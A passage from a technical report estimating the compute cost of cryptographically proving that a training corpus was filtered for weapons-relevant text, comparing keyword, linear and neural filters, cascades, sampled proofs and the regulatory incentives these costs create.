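The first problem with the low threshold arises if the proof rounds the probability itself. With 8 bits, probabilities come in steps of $1/256$, or about 0.0039, and the steps nearest the threshold are 0.0078 and 0.0117. If the prover rounds down, a score of 0.0115 becomes 0.0078, and the document wrongly stays in the corpus. At a threshold of 0.5, the same rounding would hardly matter. The developer can avoid this by comparing the log-odds with $-4.55$ and leaving out the final softmax, as with fastText.

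Errors from inside the network remain, and a low threshold probably exposes more documents to them. O'Brien and colleagues' two-stage filter removed about 5% of the final mixture at a threshold of 0.0105 and 2.02% at 0.5. About 2.65 million documents must therefore have scored between the two thresholds, which are 4.55 apart in log-odds. If their scores were evenly spread, a shift of 0.1 would change the decision on

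$$2{,}650{,}000 \times \frac{0.1}{4.55} \approx 58{,}000 \text{ documents}.$$

The real number is probably higher, since most documents are harmless and scores tend to crowd toward the low end.

This has a limited effect on recall. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, only about 1% of documents near the threshold are hazardous, or about 600 of the 58,000. The greater risk for an honest developer is that the proof fails. If the developer cleans the corpus with the floating-point classifier and later proves the whole-number version, a single retained document that the second version flags makes the claim false, and by then the model has already trained on that document.

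Lowering the threshold by half a rounding step is enough for a linear classifier, but it may not be enough for a neural network, because an error in an early layer can grow as it passes through the later ones.

The developer should therefore filter the corpus with the whole-number version. The developer converts the classifier, measures the converted version's recall, adjusts the threshold if necessary, and removes every flagged document before training starts. The claim allows extra removals, so the developer can run the floating-point version as well. The developer can also drop any document on which an intermediate value leaves the range that the proof system allows. Solberg found no such case in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 sequences designed to cause one.

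Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, tries to avoid the conversion by running the model in ordinary floating point. The proof checks randomly chosen pieces of the computation against a tolerance for rounding, but at the default settings, almost half of the computation can fall outside that tolerance. Song designed the method to catch a company that secretly serves a cheaper model, which affects most of the computation. A developer who wants to keep one hazardous page needs to change only a few numbers near the end of the network, and Song explicitly doesn't try to catch such small changes.

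### An estimate for the whole corpus

Running ModernBERT-Large's 395 million parameters over 550 billion tokens gives

$$3.95 \times 10^{8} \times 5.5 \times 10^{11} \approx 2.17 \times 10^{20} \text{ parameter-tokens}.$$

The table multiplies this by the prices above and compares the result with the 15,600 H100-hours for one training run. These are estimates from other models. They assume that the classifier reads every document, that Sable's GPU is equal to an H100, and that a GPU-hour costs $2.50, as in the estimate for keyword lists.

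| Price in picoseconds | Basis | GPU-hours | Multiple of training | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Best results for large models | 30,000 | 1.9 | $75,000 |
| 2.4 | Scaled for the classifier's width, low | 145,000 | 9 | $360,000 |
| 3.75 | Scaled for width, high | 226,000 | 15 | $570,000 |
| 6 | Near Sable's highest price for a mixture of experts | 362,000 | 23 | $905,000 |

In the middle rows, which are the most realistic, the proof would take 47 to 74 days on the 128 GPUs that could train the model in five days. Even at the lowest estimate, proving the filter takes almost twice as much compute as training the model.

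Running the classifier without a proof would take much less compute, about 590 GPU-hours at the speed of Solberg's whole-number engine, or 4% of the training compute. Proofs of large language models suggest a 40- to 100-fold overhead, which would put the proof at 24,000 to 59,000 GPU-hours. This is probably too low because the classifier is much narrower than those models.

A neural proof takes roughly a thousand to twenty thousand times as many GPU-hours as a keyword proof, which takes 16 to 33. Binding the text to its commitment accounts for most of the computation in a keyword proof but less than a thousandth of it in a neural proof, so choosing a hash function that is easy to prove would make almost no difference to the neural proof.

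Neither Sable nor FlashProve could produce this proof in its current form. Sable doesn't hide the text, and its proofs leak the classifier's weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal every weight, and the corpus would need 34 million proofs of 16,384 tokens each. With FlashProve, one commitment to the weights can serve at most 688,127 batches. At 24,576 tokens per batch, that would cover 3% of the corpus, so the developer would have to commit to the classifier 33 times and show that the weights were the same each time.

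The proofs would also fill about 8 petabytes, more than 3,000 times the size of the corpus, if they took the 239 mebibytes that Sable needs for every four sequences of 4,096 tokens. Checking them would take one processor core 28 years. Proofs for a smaller network should be shorter, but the developer would still have to compress them. Compression is one purpose of the outer proofs that Solberg plans.

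A transformer takes tokens as input, and Sable's verifier is supposed to split the text into tokens itself, which it can't do when the training data is secret. The proof therefore also has to show that the tokens spell out the committed text and that the developer split it in the standard way. Without the second check, a dishonest developer could feed the classifier a pathogen's name letter by letter. The tokens would still spell out the committed text, but the classifier might not recognise the name. Proving the standard split should add little computation to proving the network, but it needs its own constraints.

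Proving how good a secret classifier is takes far less compute than proving that it read the whole corpus. Liang and colleagues have the developer commit to a model before an auditor chooses the test texts, so the developer can't tune the model to them. An auditor could use the same order to measure a hazard filter's recall on labelled documents. At 0.5 to 6 picoseconds, a test on 10,000 documents of average length would take 0.6 to 7 GPU-hours.

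## Choosing a filter under a proving budget

The table compares the four kinds of filter on the *Deep Ignorance* corpus. The last column gives the compute needed for the proof as a share of the 15,600 H100-hours that one training run takes.

| Filter | Recall and precision | Proving cost, GPU-hours | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 98.0% and 58.3% on biology papers and rewrites; on web pages, recall unknown and precision about 11% | 16–33 | 0.1–0.2% |
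| N-gram matching | No figures for hazardous text | 20–38 | 0.1–0.2% |
| Linear classifier | No separate figures; F1 below 0.94 on synthetic weapons text | 17–34 | 0.1–0.2% |
| Neural classifier | No separate figures; F1 of 0.94 on the same text | 30,000–362,000, most likely 145,000–226,000 | 190–2,300%, most likely 930–1,450% |

In the neural row, the F1 score is for Anthropic's fine-tuned classifier, but the cost is for ModernBERT-Large, whose recall nobody has published. All the costs are estimates and exclude the overhead of making the proofs zero-knowledge.

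Proving a neural filter would likely take 4,000 to 13,000 times as much compute as proving a linear one. Among the three non-neural filters, the differences in proving compute are too small to be a reason for choosing one over another. A developer could also prove all three together. Most of the work in each proof is hashing the text, which needs doing only once, so the combined proof would take about 26 to 47 GPU-hours, or 0.2 to 0.3% of training compute. Removing every document that any of the three flags would give recall at least as high as that of the best single filter, but would also remove more harmless text.

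### A rule for other models

Let $D$ be the number of tokens in the corpus, $n$ the number of parameters in the classifier and $N$ the number in the model being trained. If the prover needs $c$ seconds per parameter and token, and the classifier reads a share $s$ of the tokens, the proof takes $c \, n \, s \, D$ GPU-seconds. Training takes about six operations per parameter and token, so on GPUs that do $R$ useful operations per second it takes $6ND/R$ GPU-seconds. Dividing one by the other gives

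$$\frac{\text{proving cost}}{\text{training cost}} \approx \frac{cR}{6} \times \frac{n}{N} \times s.$$

Corpus size cancels out of the ratio because the classifier and the model each process the corpus once. If the model makes several passes, the ratio falls in proportion.

A reasonable value for $R$ is $4 \times 10^{14}$. O'Brien and colleagues measured 558 trillion operations per second on each GPU, but they did 8.32 operations per parameter and token instead of six, mainly because they recomputed some values to save memory. Counting only the six necessary operations gives $558 \times 6/8.32 \approx 402$ trillion per second. With $c$ between 0.5 and 6 picoseconds, $cR/6$ is between 33 and 400.

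Measurements of FlashProve allow a rough check on the low end. Running a classifier takes about two operations per parameter per token, a third as many as training, so a proof with an overhead of $k$ takes $\frac{k}{3} \times \frac{n}{N}$ of the compute used for training. Pogorelec reports an overhead of 70 to 95, which gives a factor $\frac{k}{3}$ of 23 to 32, close to the low end of 33.

| Classifier | Trained model | $c$, picoseconds | Proving cost relative to training, if the classifier reads everything |
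|---|---|---|---|
| 395 million parameters | 6.9 billion | 2.4–3.75 | 9–15 times |
| 395 million | 405 billion | 2.4–3.75 | 16–24% |
| 8 billion | 405 billion | 0.6–0.94 | 80–120% |
| 395 million | Mixture of experts, 32 billion active | 2.4–3.75 | 2–3 times |

The second row is for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, where the ratio is 3% to 39% across the full range of $c$. A proof that is impractical for a small research model is therefore feasible for a frontier model, though still expensive.

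The 8-billion-parameter classifier has 20 times as many parameters as ModernBERT-Large but costs only about five times as much to prove, because wider networks need fewer lookups per parameter. Models of that size typically represent each token with 4,096 numbers, four times as many as ModernBERT-Large. The classifier's $c$ is scaled from Solberg's results for Qwen2.5-32B to a width of 4,096.

For a mixture of experts, $N$ is the number of parameters active on each token, because that determines the training compute. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give the example of Kimi K2, which has roughly a trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion on each token. A neural proof for this model would take two to three times as much compute as the training. Someone who judged it by its total size would take it for a frontier model, with a proof that needs much less compute than the training.

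For a full neural proof with ModernBERT-Large to take no more than 1% of training compute, the trained model would need 6 to 10 trillion active parameters. Proofs for simpler filters use a small, fixed amount of compute per token, so their share of training compute shrinks as the model grows. At 405 billion parameters, proving a keyword list would take about 0.002 to 0.004%.

### Proving a cascade

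In a cascade, the neural classifier reads only what the keyword list flags, so $s$ is well below 1. The proof has to cover three kinds of document:

- For a document the list cleared, the prover shows that it contains fewer than two hits.
- For a document the list escalated and the classifier cleared, the prover shows that the classifier's score is below the threshold.
- For a document the classifier removed, the prover shows nothing, since the document isn't in the retained corpus.

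The two cases for retained documents fit into one equation. For each document, the prover commits to its number of hits $h$ and a marker $e$, which is 1 if the classifier cleared the document and 0 otherwise. It then proves that

$$(1 - e)\,h\,(h - 1) = 0.$$

If $e$ is 0, the number of hits must be 0 or 1. If $e$ is 1, the equation holds for any number of hits, but the prover must also look up the document's hash in a committed table of documents with a proven low score. A dishonest developer gains nothing by setting $e$ to 1 for a document that the list cleared, because that only adds a classifier run to the proof. The table's size reveals roughly how many escalated documents the developer kept, unless the developer pads it with dummy entries.

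O'Brien and colleagues don't report how many tokens their classifier read, but their operation counts give an estimate. Classifying the flagged documents took $6.92 \times 10^{19}$ operations for the web corpus and $7.77 \times 10^{18}$ for the final mixture. At two operations per parameter and token,

$$\frac{6.92 \times 10^{19} + 7.77 \times 10^{18}}{2 \times 3.95 \times 10^{8}} \approx 97 \text{ billion tokens}.$$

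The documents flagged by the list contain 18% of the corpus's text but make up only about 9% of its documents, so they must be about twice as long as the average. This makes sense because a longer document has more chances to contain two listed terms. A developer who budgets for a cascade by counting documents would underestimate the proving cost by half.

Proving the classifier on 97 billion tokens takes about 5,000 to 64,000 GPU-hours, and most likely 26,000 to 40,000. The likely range is still 1.6 to 2.6 times the training compute for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. For a 405-billion-parameter model with the same share of escalated text, proving would take about 3 to 4% of training compute.

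These figures are upper limits because they include the removed documents, which need no proof. In the final mixture, the list flagged 9.36% of documents and the two-stage filter removed 4.96%, more than half of those flagged. Lowering the classifier's threshold removes more documents, which raises recall and reduces the amount of proving. If the threshold is so low that the developer removes everything the list flags, the cascade works the same as the keyword list alone.

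The second stage lets the developer pay to keep escalated text that it would otherwise remove. An escalated document averages about 2,270 tokens, and proving its score takes 2 to 3.4 GPU-seconds, or about 0.2 cents at $2.50 per GPU-hour. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, this is 9 to 15 times the cost of training on the same document. Few documents are worth that much, though some, such as textbooks and review papers, may be. Since the claim allows extra removals, the developer could prove scores for only the tenth of the escalated text that it values most, remove the rest, and pay a tenth of the price.

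### Setting the two thresholds together

If the first stage is a linear classifier, the developer has to set two thresholds, and the best value of one depends on the other. The example here assumes a target recall of 93% and a full neural proof that takes 145,000 GPU-hours. Every number in the example except the 145,000 is invented.

| Recall of first stage | Tokens escalated | Recall needed in second stage | Second-stage proof, GPU-hours |
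|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 18% | 94.9% | 26,000 |
| 96% | 10% | 96.9% | 14,500 |
| 94% | 6% | 98.9% | 8,700 |

All three settings have the same recall, but the last costs a third as much to prove as the first. However, the last setting requires a very low threshold for the neural classifier, which will therefore remove much of the harmless text it processes.

*CascadeFilter* (He, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) searches for such combinations automatically. In its system, a small language model answers questions about a document from an extract. If the answer is uncertain, the model reads the full document, and if it is still uncertain, the document goes to a large reference model. The total cost is the sum of the costs of every stage each document reaches. For each first threshold, the search finds the most lenient second threshold that still meets the accuracy target. It then chooses the pair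 with the lowest total cost.

The search is simpler for a hazard cascade. Its first stage can only clear a document or escalate it, so escalating more documents never lowers recall. In *CascadeFilter*, the small model can give either answer, so escalating more documents can replace a right answer with a wrong one.

Their accuracy target would be a poor choice here. If 1% of documents are hazardous, a filter that keeps everything is 99% accurate, so the developer should set a target for recall instead. He and colleagues also guarantee only agreement with the reference model, which can be wrong. Their practice of fixing the list of candidate thresholds before drawing the labelled sample is worth copying, because a developer who keeps adjusting thresholds until the filter classifies the test documents correctly will overestimate its recall.

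### Proving a random sample

The largest savings come from proving the filter on only some of the documents. After the developer commits to the retained corpus, the verifier draws $m$ documents at random, and the developer proves that the filter would keep each of them. If the filter would flag a share $p$ of the retained corpus, the chance that all $m$ documents pass is

$$(1 - p)^m \approx e^{-pm}.$$

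For this to be no more than $\delta$, the sample has to have about

$$m \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{p}$$

documents. With $\delta = 0.01$, the numerator is 4.6. The table shows the cost of sampling the *Deep Ignorance* corpus with ModernBERT-Large at 2.4 to 3.75 picoseconds.

| Flagged share ruled out | That share of the corpus, in documents | Sample needed | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 499,000 | 4,600 | 1.3–2.1 |
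| 1 in 10,000 | 49,900 | 46,000 | 13–21 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4,990 | 460,000 | 130–210 |
| 1 in a million | 499 | 4.6 million | 1,300–2,100 |

The last row spans 280 to 3,300 GPU-hours over the full range of $c$. A budget of 1% of training, or 156 GPU-hours, is enough to rule out a share of roughly one in 100,000.

The 99% confidence means that a corpus with more than the stated share of flagged documents would fail the test at least 99 times in 100. It doesn't mean this corpus has a 99% chance of being clean, which would also depend on how likely the developer was to cheat. As with a full proof, hazardous documents that the filter misses still pass.

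The sample needed to rule out a given share of flagged documents is about the same size for any large corpus, so it takes a smaller fraction of the full proof as the corpus grows. But the same share allows more flagged documents in a larger corpus. One in a million is about 500 documents in this corpus and about 14,000 in one of 15.6 trillion tokens, the amount implied by the published training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. To rule out $k$ flagged documents with 99% confidence, the verifier has to sample a fraction $4.6/k$ of the corpus, whatever its size, so $s$ in the scaling rule becomes $4.6/k$. Ruling out 500 documents therefore takes a little under 1% of the compute of a full proof, or 0.14 to 0.22% of training compute for a 405-billion-parameter model with the 395-million-parameter classifier.

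At that point, running the filter can take more compute than proving it. An honest developer still has to run the classifier on the whole corpus, because every document in the sample must pass. This takes about $n/3N$ of the training compute. For an 8-billion-parameter classifier ($n$) and a 405-billion-parameter model ($N$), that is 0.66%, while a sampled proof that rules out one in a million would take 0.03 to 0.04%.

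### Why Hoeffding's bound fails here

Hoeffding's inequality is a standard tool for deciding how large a sample should be, and it gives a useless answer in this case. It says that the true share exceeds the share in the sample by $t$ or more with a probability of at most $e^{-2mt^2}$. With no flagged documents in the sample and $t$ set to one in a million, the required sample for 99% confidence is

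$$m = \frac{\ln 100}{2 \times (10^{-6})^2} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{12} \text{ documents},$$

which is 4,600 times as many as the corpus contains. Applied to the sample of 4.6 million, the inequality rules out only a share above 0.07%, or about 350,000 documents.

The inequality is correct, but it has to hold for every possible share, including shares near one half, where random samples vary most. The number of flagged documents in a sample varies much less when they are rare. The formula $\ln(1/\delta)/p$ relies on that fact and is the right one when the verifier accepts no flagged documents. If the verifier tolerates one, the numerator for 99% confidence rises from 4.6 to 6.6. The parties have to agree before the draw on how many flagged documents are allowed.

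### What sampling can't promise

A sampled proof provides almost no evidence about any single document. A sample of 4.6 million documents from a corpus of 499 million has a 0.9% chance of including any given one. If a developer has hidden ten hazardous documents, the sample has a 9% chance of including at least one of them. With 100 hidden documents, the chance rises to 60%. To have a 99% chance of finding one particular document, the verifier would have to sample 99% of the corpus.

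How much this matters depends on what a model can learn from a few documents. Five hundred average documents contain about 550,000 tokens. The filtered *Deep Ignorance* models withstood up to 300 million tokens of deliberate retraining on biothreat-related text, so 550,000 tokens spread through pretraining would probably teach models of that size little. A larger model, however, might need only one clear protocol, and Rathi and Radford caution that models which learn efficiently might pick up a capability from a few mislabelled examples.

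The filter's misses also limit how strict a sample is worthwhile. If 1% of the unfiltered corpus is hazardous and the filter has a recall of 98%, about 100,000 hazardous documents remain after honest filtering. Using 1,300 GPU-hours to rule out another 500 seems excessive when 13 to 21 would rule out another 50,000. The comparison isn't quite fair, because accidental misses vary in usefulness and a dishonest developer would keep the most useful documents. Still, a verifier who worries more about accidents than fraud should use the budget to improve recall first.

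Because documents also differ in length, a developer could paste all of its hazardous text into one document, which would count as only one of 499 million. The verifier can prevent this by drawing random positions in the text and testing the passage around each, so that $p$ becomes a share of the text instead of a share of the documents.

### Where the random numbers come from

The developer must not be able to predict or influence the sample. Lim and Yong demonstrate the danger in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), using a system for sampled proofs of language-model answers. If the system derives the sample from the commitment alone, a cheating prover can make a trivial change, commit again, and repeat until the new sample misses the false part. On GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds.

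A training corpus has the same weakness. With 500 flagged documents and a sample of 4.6 million, about one draw in 100 misses all the flagged documents. The developer could change a comma in a harmless document, recompute the Merkle root and repeat this until a draw misses them all. That would take about 100 attempts on average, or just over a second at the speed that Lim and Yong measured.

Their remedy is to have an outside party record exactly one commitment before the random value exists. The value can then come from the auditor or from a public source of randomness at a time fixed in advance. The problem would return if the developer could register several commitments and choose among them later, or choose which past random value to use. Refusing to answer after seeing the sample has to count as a failure, or the developer could withdraw whenever the draw was unfavourable.

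The verifier also needs a rule for repeat attempts. An honest developer may fail because of a rounding difference, remove the document and ask for another draw, but a dishonest developer could use the same process to remove only the documents that the verifier found. If the verifier allows five attempts, each should have an error of $\delta/5$, which raises the numerator from 4.6 to 6.2.

### Sampling only the second stage

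Sampling works well with a cascade. The developer proves the keyword list on every document, which takes little compute, and the verifier samples only from the documents that the list flagged and the classifier cleared. There are at most 43 million of these, so 500 bad documents make up a larger share and a smaller sample of about 395,000 is enough. The flagged documents are longer, but the neural part of the proof still takes only 240 to 370 GPU-hours.

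The table compares the main options. Both sampled proofs rule out 500 flagged documents with 99% confidence. The figures in the 405-billion-parameter column are for a corpus of 15.6 trillion tokens, assuming the same mix of documents.

| Proof | Share of training, 6.9-billion-parameter model | Share of training, 405-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list or linear classifier, every document | 0.1–0.2% | 0.002–0.004% |
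| Neural classifier, every document | 930–1,450% | 16–24% |
| Cascade, every document | 160–260% | 3–4% |
| Neural classifier, sample | 9–13% | 0.14–0.22% |
| Cascade with a sampled second stage | 1.6–2.6% | 0.03–0.04% |

The last option still misses whatever the list misses. The sampled neural proof doesn't have this problem, which is a good reason to accept its higher proving cost if the list turns out to have poor recall on web pages.

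### Distilling the classifier

Another way to reduce the compute a filter needs is to train a small classifier to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation. Rathi and Radford labeled individual tokens as medical or not using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They then trained small classifiers on the labels. These classifiers did better than ones trained in the usual supervised way, and running them took a small fraction of the pretraining compute.

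The small network's proving time depends on its shape as well as its size. Halving the number of layers halves both the parameters and the lookups, so the proof takes about half as long. Halving the width saves about the same time, because it also halves the lookups, but it leaves only a quarter of the parameters. A shallow, wide network is therefore the better choice, if it can still do the task.

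Reducing the computation in attention can also shorten proving time. In the proofs by Liang and colleagues, softmax took 56 to 64% of the proving time for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The products that compare tokens took 4.6 seconds for a model with 12 attention heads (parallel sets of comparisons) and 10.3 seconds for one with 32. Solberg found the same tendency in larger models: Qwen3-32B has the same depth and width as Qwen2.5-32B but 64 heads instead of 40, and its proofs took 1.3 to 1.9 times as long, though other changes account for some of this. A distilled filter should therefore have few heads and process text in short passages, as long as it keeps the context it needs.

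According to *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, the length of the text affects proving time much more than the precision of the weights does.

Distillation alone won't bring a full neural proof within a small budget. With ModernBERT-Large cut from 28 layers to seven, the proof would still take roughly 36,000 to 57,000 GPU-hours, more than twice the training compute in the running example. For the proof to take only 1% of that compute, the network could have only about 270,000 to 430,000 parameters, and probably fewer, because such a narrow network would need more lookups per parameter.

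The developer can also distil the neural classifier into a linear one. The developer uses the large network to label a few million documents, trains fastText on the labels, and lowers the threshold until the linear classifier flags nearly everything that the network flagged. The developer then removes whatever either classifier flags but proves only the linear one, which takes 17 to 34 GPU-hours. If the network catches 95% of hazardous documents and the linear classifier flags 98% of those, the proof covers a filter with a recall of at least 93%. Lowering the threshold also removes more harmless text, but Rathi and Radford's results with low thresholds suggest that large models can tolerate this loss better than small ones.

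### Proving only some layers

A prover can also save work by proving only part of the network. In Lim and Yong's system, the prover cuts the network into segments of about half a layer and commits to the values that pass between them. The verifier then picks segments at random, and the prover proves these along with the first and last segments, which tie the computation to the input and the answer. For TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, proving seven of the 47 segments took 22% of the time needed to prove them all.

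For a hazard filter, proving only some of the network's segments is a worse use of the budget than sampling documents. A developer can get a hazardous document through by falsifying only one segment in the middle of the network and computing the rest honestly from the false values. Five of the seven proven segments were chosen at random from 45, so the verifier would have had an 11% chance of catching this. If the prover instead spent the same 22% of the full proving time on complete proofs for 22% of the documents, the chance would be 22%.

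The chance of detecting a single false segment is even lower for larger models. For Llama-2-70B, Lim and Yong proved three random segments out of 161, which would detect it 1.9% of the time. Proving 20 would raise the chance to 12.4%. Sampling layers makes sense when even one complete proof is too large for the available memory, which may be the case for a 70-billion-parameter judge but isn't for a classifier with 395 million parameters.

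Their second technique is more useful here. They packed 12 requests into one proof, using a mask to keep the requests from influencing one another, and this took 6.5 times less proving time than 12 separate proofs. A filter proof can pack short documents together in the same way, and the cost estimates above already assume large batches.

### A procedure for choosing

1. Measure recall on ordinary documents from the unfiltered corpus, using the exact version of each filter that the proof would cover. If a filter catches all of 90 randomly chosen hazardous documents, its recall is at least 95% with 99% confidence. At a base rate of 1%, finding 90 means labelling about 9,000 documents. A filter that misses any of them needs a larger test.
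2. Decide what the proof has to rule out. If one hazardous document would be a serious breach, only a full proof will do, and for most models that means a cheap filter. If the concern is carelessness or large-scale cheating, a sample is enough.
3. Convert the budget into GPU-hours. One percent of the training compute is 156 GPU-hours for the *Deep Ignorance* model and about 264,000 for a model like Llama 3.1 405B.
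4. Start with the keyword list, n-gram matching and a linear classifier together, proved on every document. If their combined recall is high enough and the developer can afford to lose the text they flag, there is no need for a neural proof.
5. If recall is high enough but the filters remove too much, add a neural second stage for the flagged documents worth keeping. Estimate its cost from the share of tokens escalated, and sample the second stage if a full proof is over budget.
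6. If the cheap filters miss too much, run a neural classifier on the whole corpus. Use the scaling rule to see whether a full proof is affordable. If it isn't, try a shallower classifier, then a sampled proof, and keep the cheap filters' full proof alongside it.
7. Run the exact filter on the final corpus, remove everything it flags, and only then commit and ask for the random draw.

For the *Deep Ignorance* model with a 1% budget, step 5 leads to a cascade whose sampled second stage rules out roughly 1,000 to 1,500 flagged documents instead of 500. For a 405-billion-parameter model, a 1% budget would easily cover a sampled proof of the neural classifier on all kinds of text, including pages with no listed terms.

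A developer can see some signs of a wrong choice before training. If a random sample of retained pages contains hazardous ones at a rate well above the share that the proof rules out, the developer has paid for a strict proof of a weak filter and should spend the money on improving recall instead. If the second stage of a cascade processes far more than 18% of the tokens, the cascade needs a more selective first stage or a larger budget. The second stage could easily exceed that share on a corpus that contains more science than this one.

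Other signs appear only in the trained model. Scores on weapons-related questions may hardly fall, as happened when Chen and colleagues added a prompted classifier that had looked best on the synthetic test. Scores may also fall both on those questions and in neighbouring subjects such as ordinary virology, which suggests that the threshold is too low or the list too broad. Training a small model on the filtered data first lets a developer find both problems while the filter is still easy to change.

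## Whether a demand for proof favours weaker filters

No developer seems to have published a cryptographic proof that it filtered weapons-relevant text, and no law seems to require one, though there may be exceptions. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues wrote that no technical means existed to check developers' claims about training, so regulators rely on what developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all depend on self-reported figures even for training compute. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) proposes mandatory filtering and says the EU's AI Act offers some legal basis for it, but this is still a proposal.

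Nobody has been able to observe how developers choose filters when they must prove their filtering. The argument that they would choose weaker filters rests on incentives.

### The incentive to prove a cheap filter

Suppose a regulator requires proof that a developer filtered its corpus but sets no standard for the filter. For the *Deep Ignorance* corpus, proving a neural classifier takes thousands of times as much compute as proving a keyword list. Both proofs satisfy the rule, so a developer that cares only about compliance picks the list. It also has a reason to keep the list short, since fewer terms remove less text and even a one-term list would comply.

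The developer could also run a better filter, since the proof allows extra removals. But running a neural classifier on the whole corpus takes about 4% of the training compute and removes more text, and the developer gets no credit for it under the rule.

Some developers would use neural filters even if no rule required them. O'Brien's team and Anthropic both tested neural hazard filters voluntarily, and Hausenloy and colleagues note that Meta used fastText and a small transformer to filter Llama 3's training data, though mainly for quality. A demand for proof would most affect developers that filter only because they have to.

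Small developers have the strongest incentive to choose a filter that takes little compute to prove. A full proof of a neural classifier takes 16 to 24% of training compute for a 405-billion-parameter model, but 9 to 15 times the training compute for a 6.9-billion-parameter one. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, expects governments and companies to accept verification only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. By a similar standard, a full proof would be practical for a small developer only if the filter were a keyword list, n-gram matching or a linear classifier. A sampled proof of a neural classifier would also be practical, if the rule accepts samples.

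A regulator could exempt small training runs, as Hausenloy and colleagues suggest for a related duty to report datasets. Developers just above the limit would still have an incentive to use weaker filters. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about $10^{25}$ operations, the point at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. By the scaling rule for proving compute, a full neural proof for that model would need 63 to 99% as much compute as training it.

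A simple filter may also become outdated if the rule specifies it in advance. When researchers give a new method a new name, a keyword list misses it until someone adds the term, whereas a neural classifier may recognise the subject from the surrounding text. Updating the list is technically easy, since the developer only has to rebuild a table and use another few dozen GPU-hours for the proof. Delays are more likely to come from the regulator, which has to agree on the new terms and decide whether they apply to models already in training.

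*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design meant to allow for such changes. A separate processor, sealed in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip, would check what the chip does and could block it unless its owner installs updated rules about every three months. Nobody has built a complete version.

### How ease of checking has shaped other rules

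Governments seem to favour rules they can check. Ansari gives three reasons why training compute became the main target of AI regulation. Large training runs are detectable because they need data centres that draw a lot of power, governments can restrict access to the chips, and anyone with the records can count the operations. Training data and algorithms are harder to control in all three respects.

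However, the number of operations is only a proxy for danger. The EU's threshold is fixed, while the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. Two models trained with the same number of operations can also have very different amounts of virology in their training data. A rule about filters could fail similarly if regulators took a valid proof to mean that the corpus was safe.

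Arms control offers a more hopeful precedent. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that new ways of verifying missiles late in the Cold War widened the range of realistic agreements and eventually made the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible. If the same holds for filters, cheaper neural proofs would let regulators demand better filters. But states also adopt rules they can't verify. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 without a verification regime, and some states have violated it.

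Researchers who build proof systems already accept some loss of quality to make proving easier. Balan and colleagues describe zkMLaaS, which proves randomly chosen parts of a training run. Its simplified arithmetic lowers the trained model's accuracy by 1 to 4%. A developer might accept a similar loss in a filter, for example by roughly approximating an operation that takes a lot of computation to prove.

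These cases are only indirect evidence. None of them shows a company replacing a good safety measure with a worse one because the worse one was easier to verify.

### Removing everything the list flags

The incentive could also push developers towards blunter filters, which remove more text than necessary. In a cascade, keeping a document that the keyword list flagged takes 2 to 3.4 GPU-seconds of proving, while deleting it takes none.

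A developer that deletes everything the list flags, without further review, keeps the list's recall but loses useful text. Much of what the *Deep Ignorance* list flags is likely to be ordinary biology and medicine. The filtered models' general scores barely fell, but the loss might matter much more to a company that sells a model to hospitals or drug developers.

The easiest way to recover the text is to loosen the rule, for example by removing a document only if it has three listed terms instead of two. The numbers in this example are invented, except for the precision at two matches, which is close to the 11% estimated for the real list.

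| Matches needed for removal | Hazardous documents removed, out of 1,000 | Harmless documents removed | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 980 | 8,000 | 98% | 11% |
| 3 | 920 | 4,000 | 92% | 19% |
| 4 | 840 | 2,200 | 84% | 28% |

Raising the threshold from two matches to three keeps 4,000 more harmless documents in the training data. It also keeps 60 more hazardous ones, so the filter misses 80 instead of 20. Because precision improves, the change looks like an improvement unless someone also measures recall.

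The additional misses would probably include many short documents, because a one-page laboratory protocol may contain only two listed terms, while a long review article can reach three matches by chance.

The proof hardly changes. Where the developer used to show that the number of matches $c$ satisfies $c(c-1) = 0$, it now shows that

$$c(c-1)(c-2) = 0.$$

Proving that a loosened filter was applied takes about the same computation as proving that the original was, and the verifier will accept either proof. If the filter is public, the verifier can read the new rule but still can't tell from the proof how many more hazardous documents get through.

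### The 500,000-fold estimate

The incentive to choose a simpler filter depends on how much computation it takes to prove that a neural filter was run, and that amount may be falling fast enough for the incentive to disappear. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a widely cited estimate that zero-knowledge proofs take about 500,000 times as much computation as the work they prove. At that level, proving a neural filter looks impractical.

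The estimate combines two speeds for a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. The zkLLM system took 803 seconds to make one proof, while ordinary software generated 668 tokens per second on the same type of GPU. Baker and colleagues counted the proof as covering one token, which gives

$$803 \times 668 \approx 536{,}000.$$

But zkLLM's proof covered a text of 2,048 tokens. Counting all of them gives

$$\frac{803 \times 668}{2{,}048} \approx 262.$$

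Counting one token per proof makes sense for a chatbot if every new token needs its own proof, though Xia and colleagues note that recent systems prove a whole generated answer at once. A hazard filter only reads existing documents, so the relevant count is the number of tokens it reads. The figure of 262 is too low for a filter, because GPUs read text faster than they generate it. A better comparison is FlashProve's proving time, which according to Song is 71 to 93 times as long as the model takes to read the prompt.

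Baker and colleagues also objected that existing proofs reveal the model's architecture. This is a serious problem for a flagship model but a small one for a filter, because the developer can use a published architecture for the filter and hide only its weights and the text.

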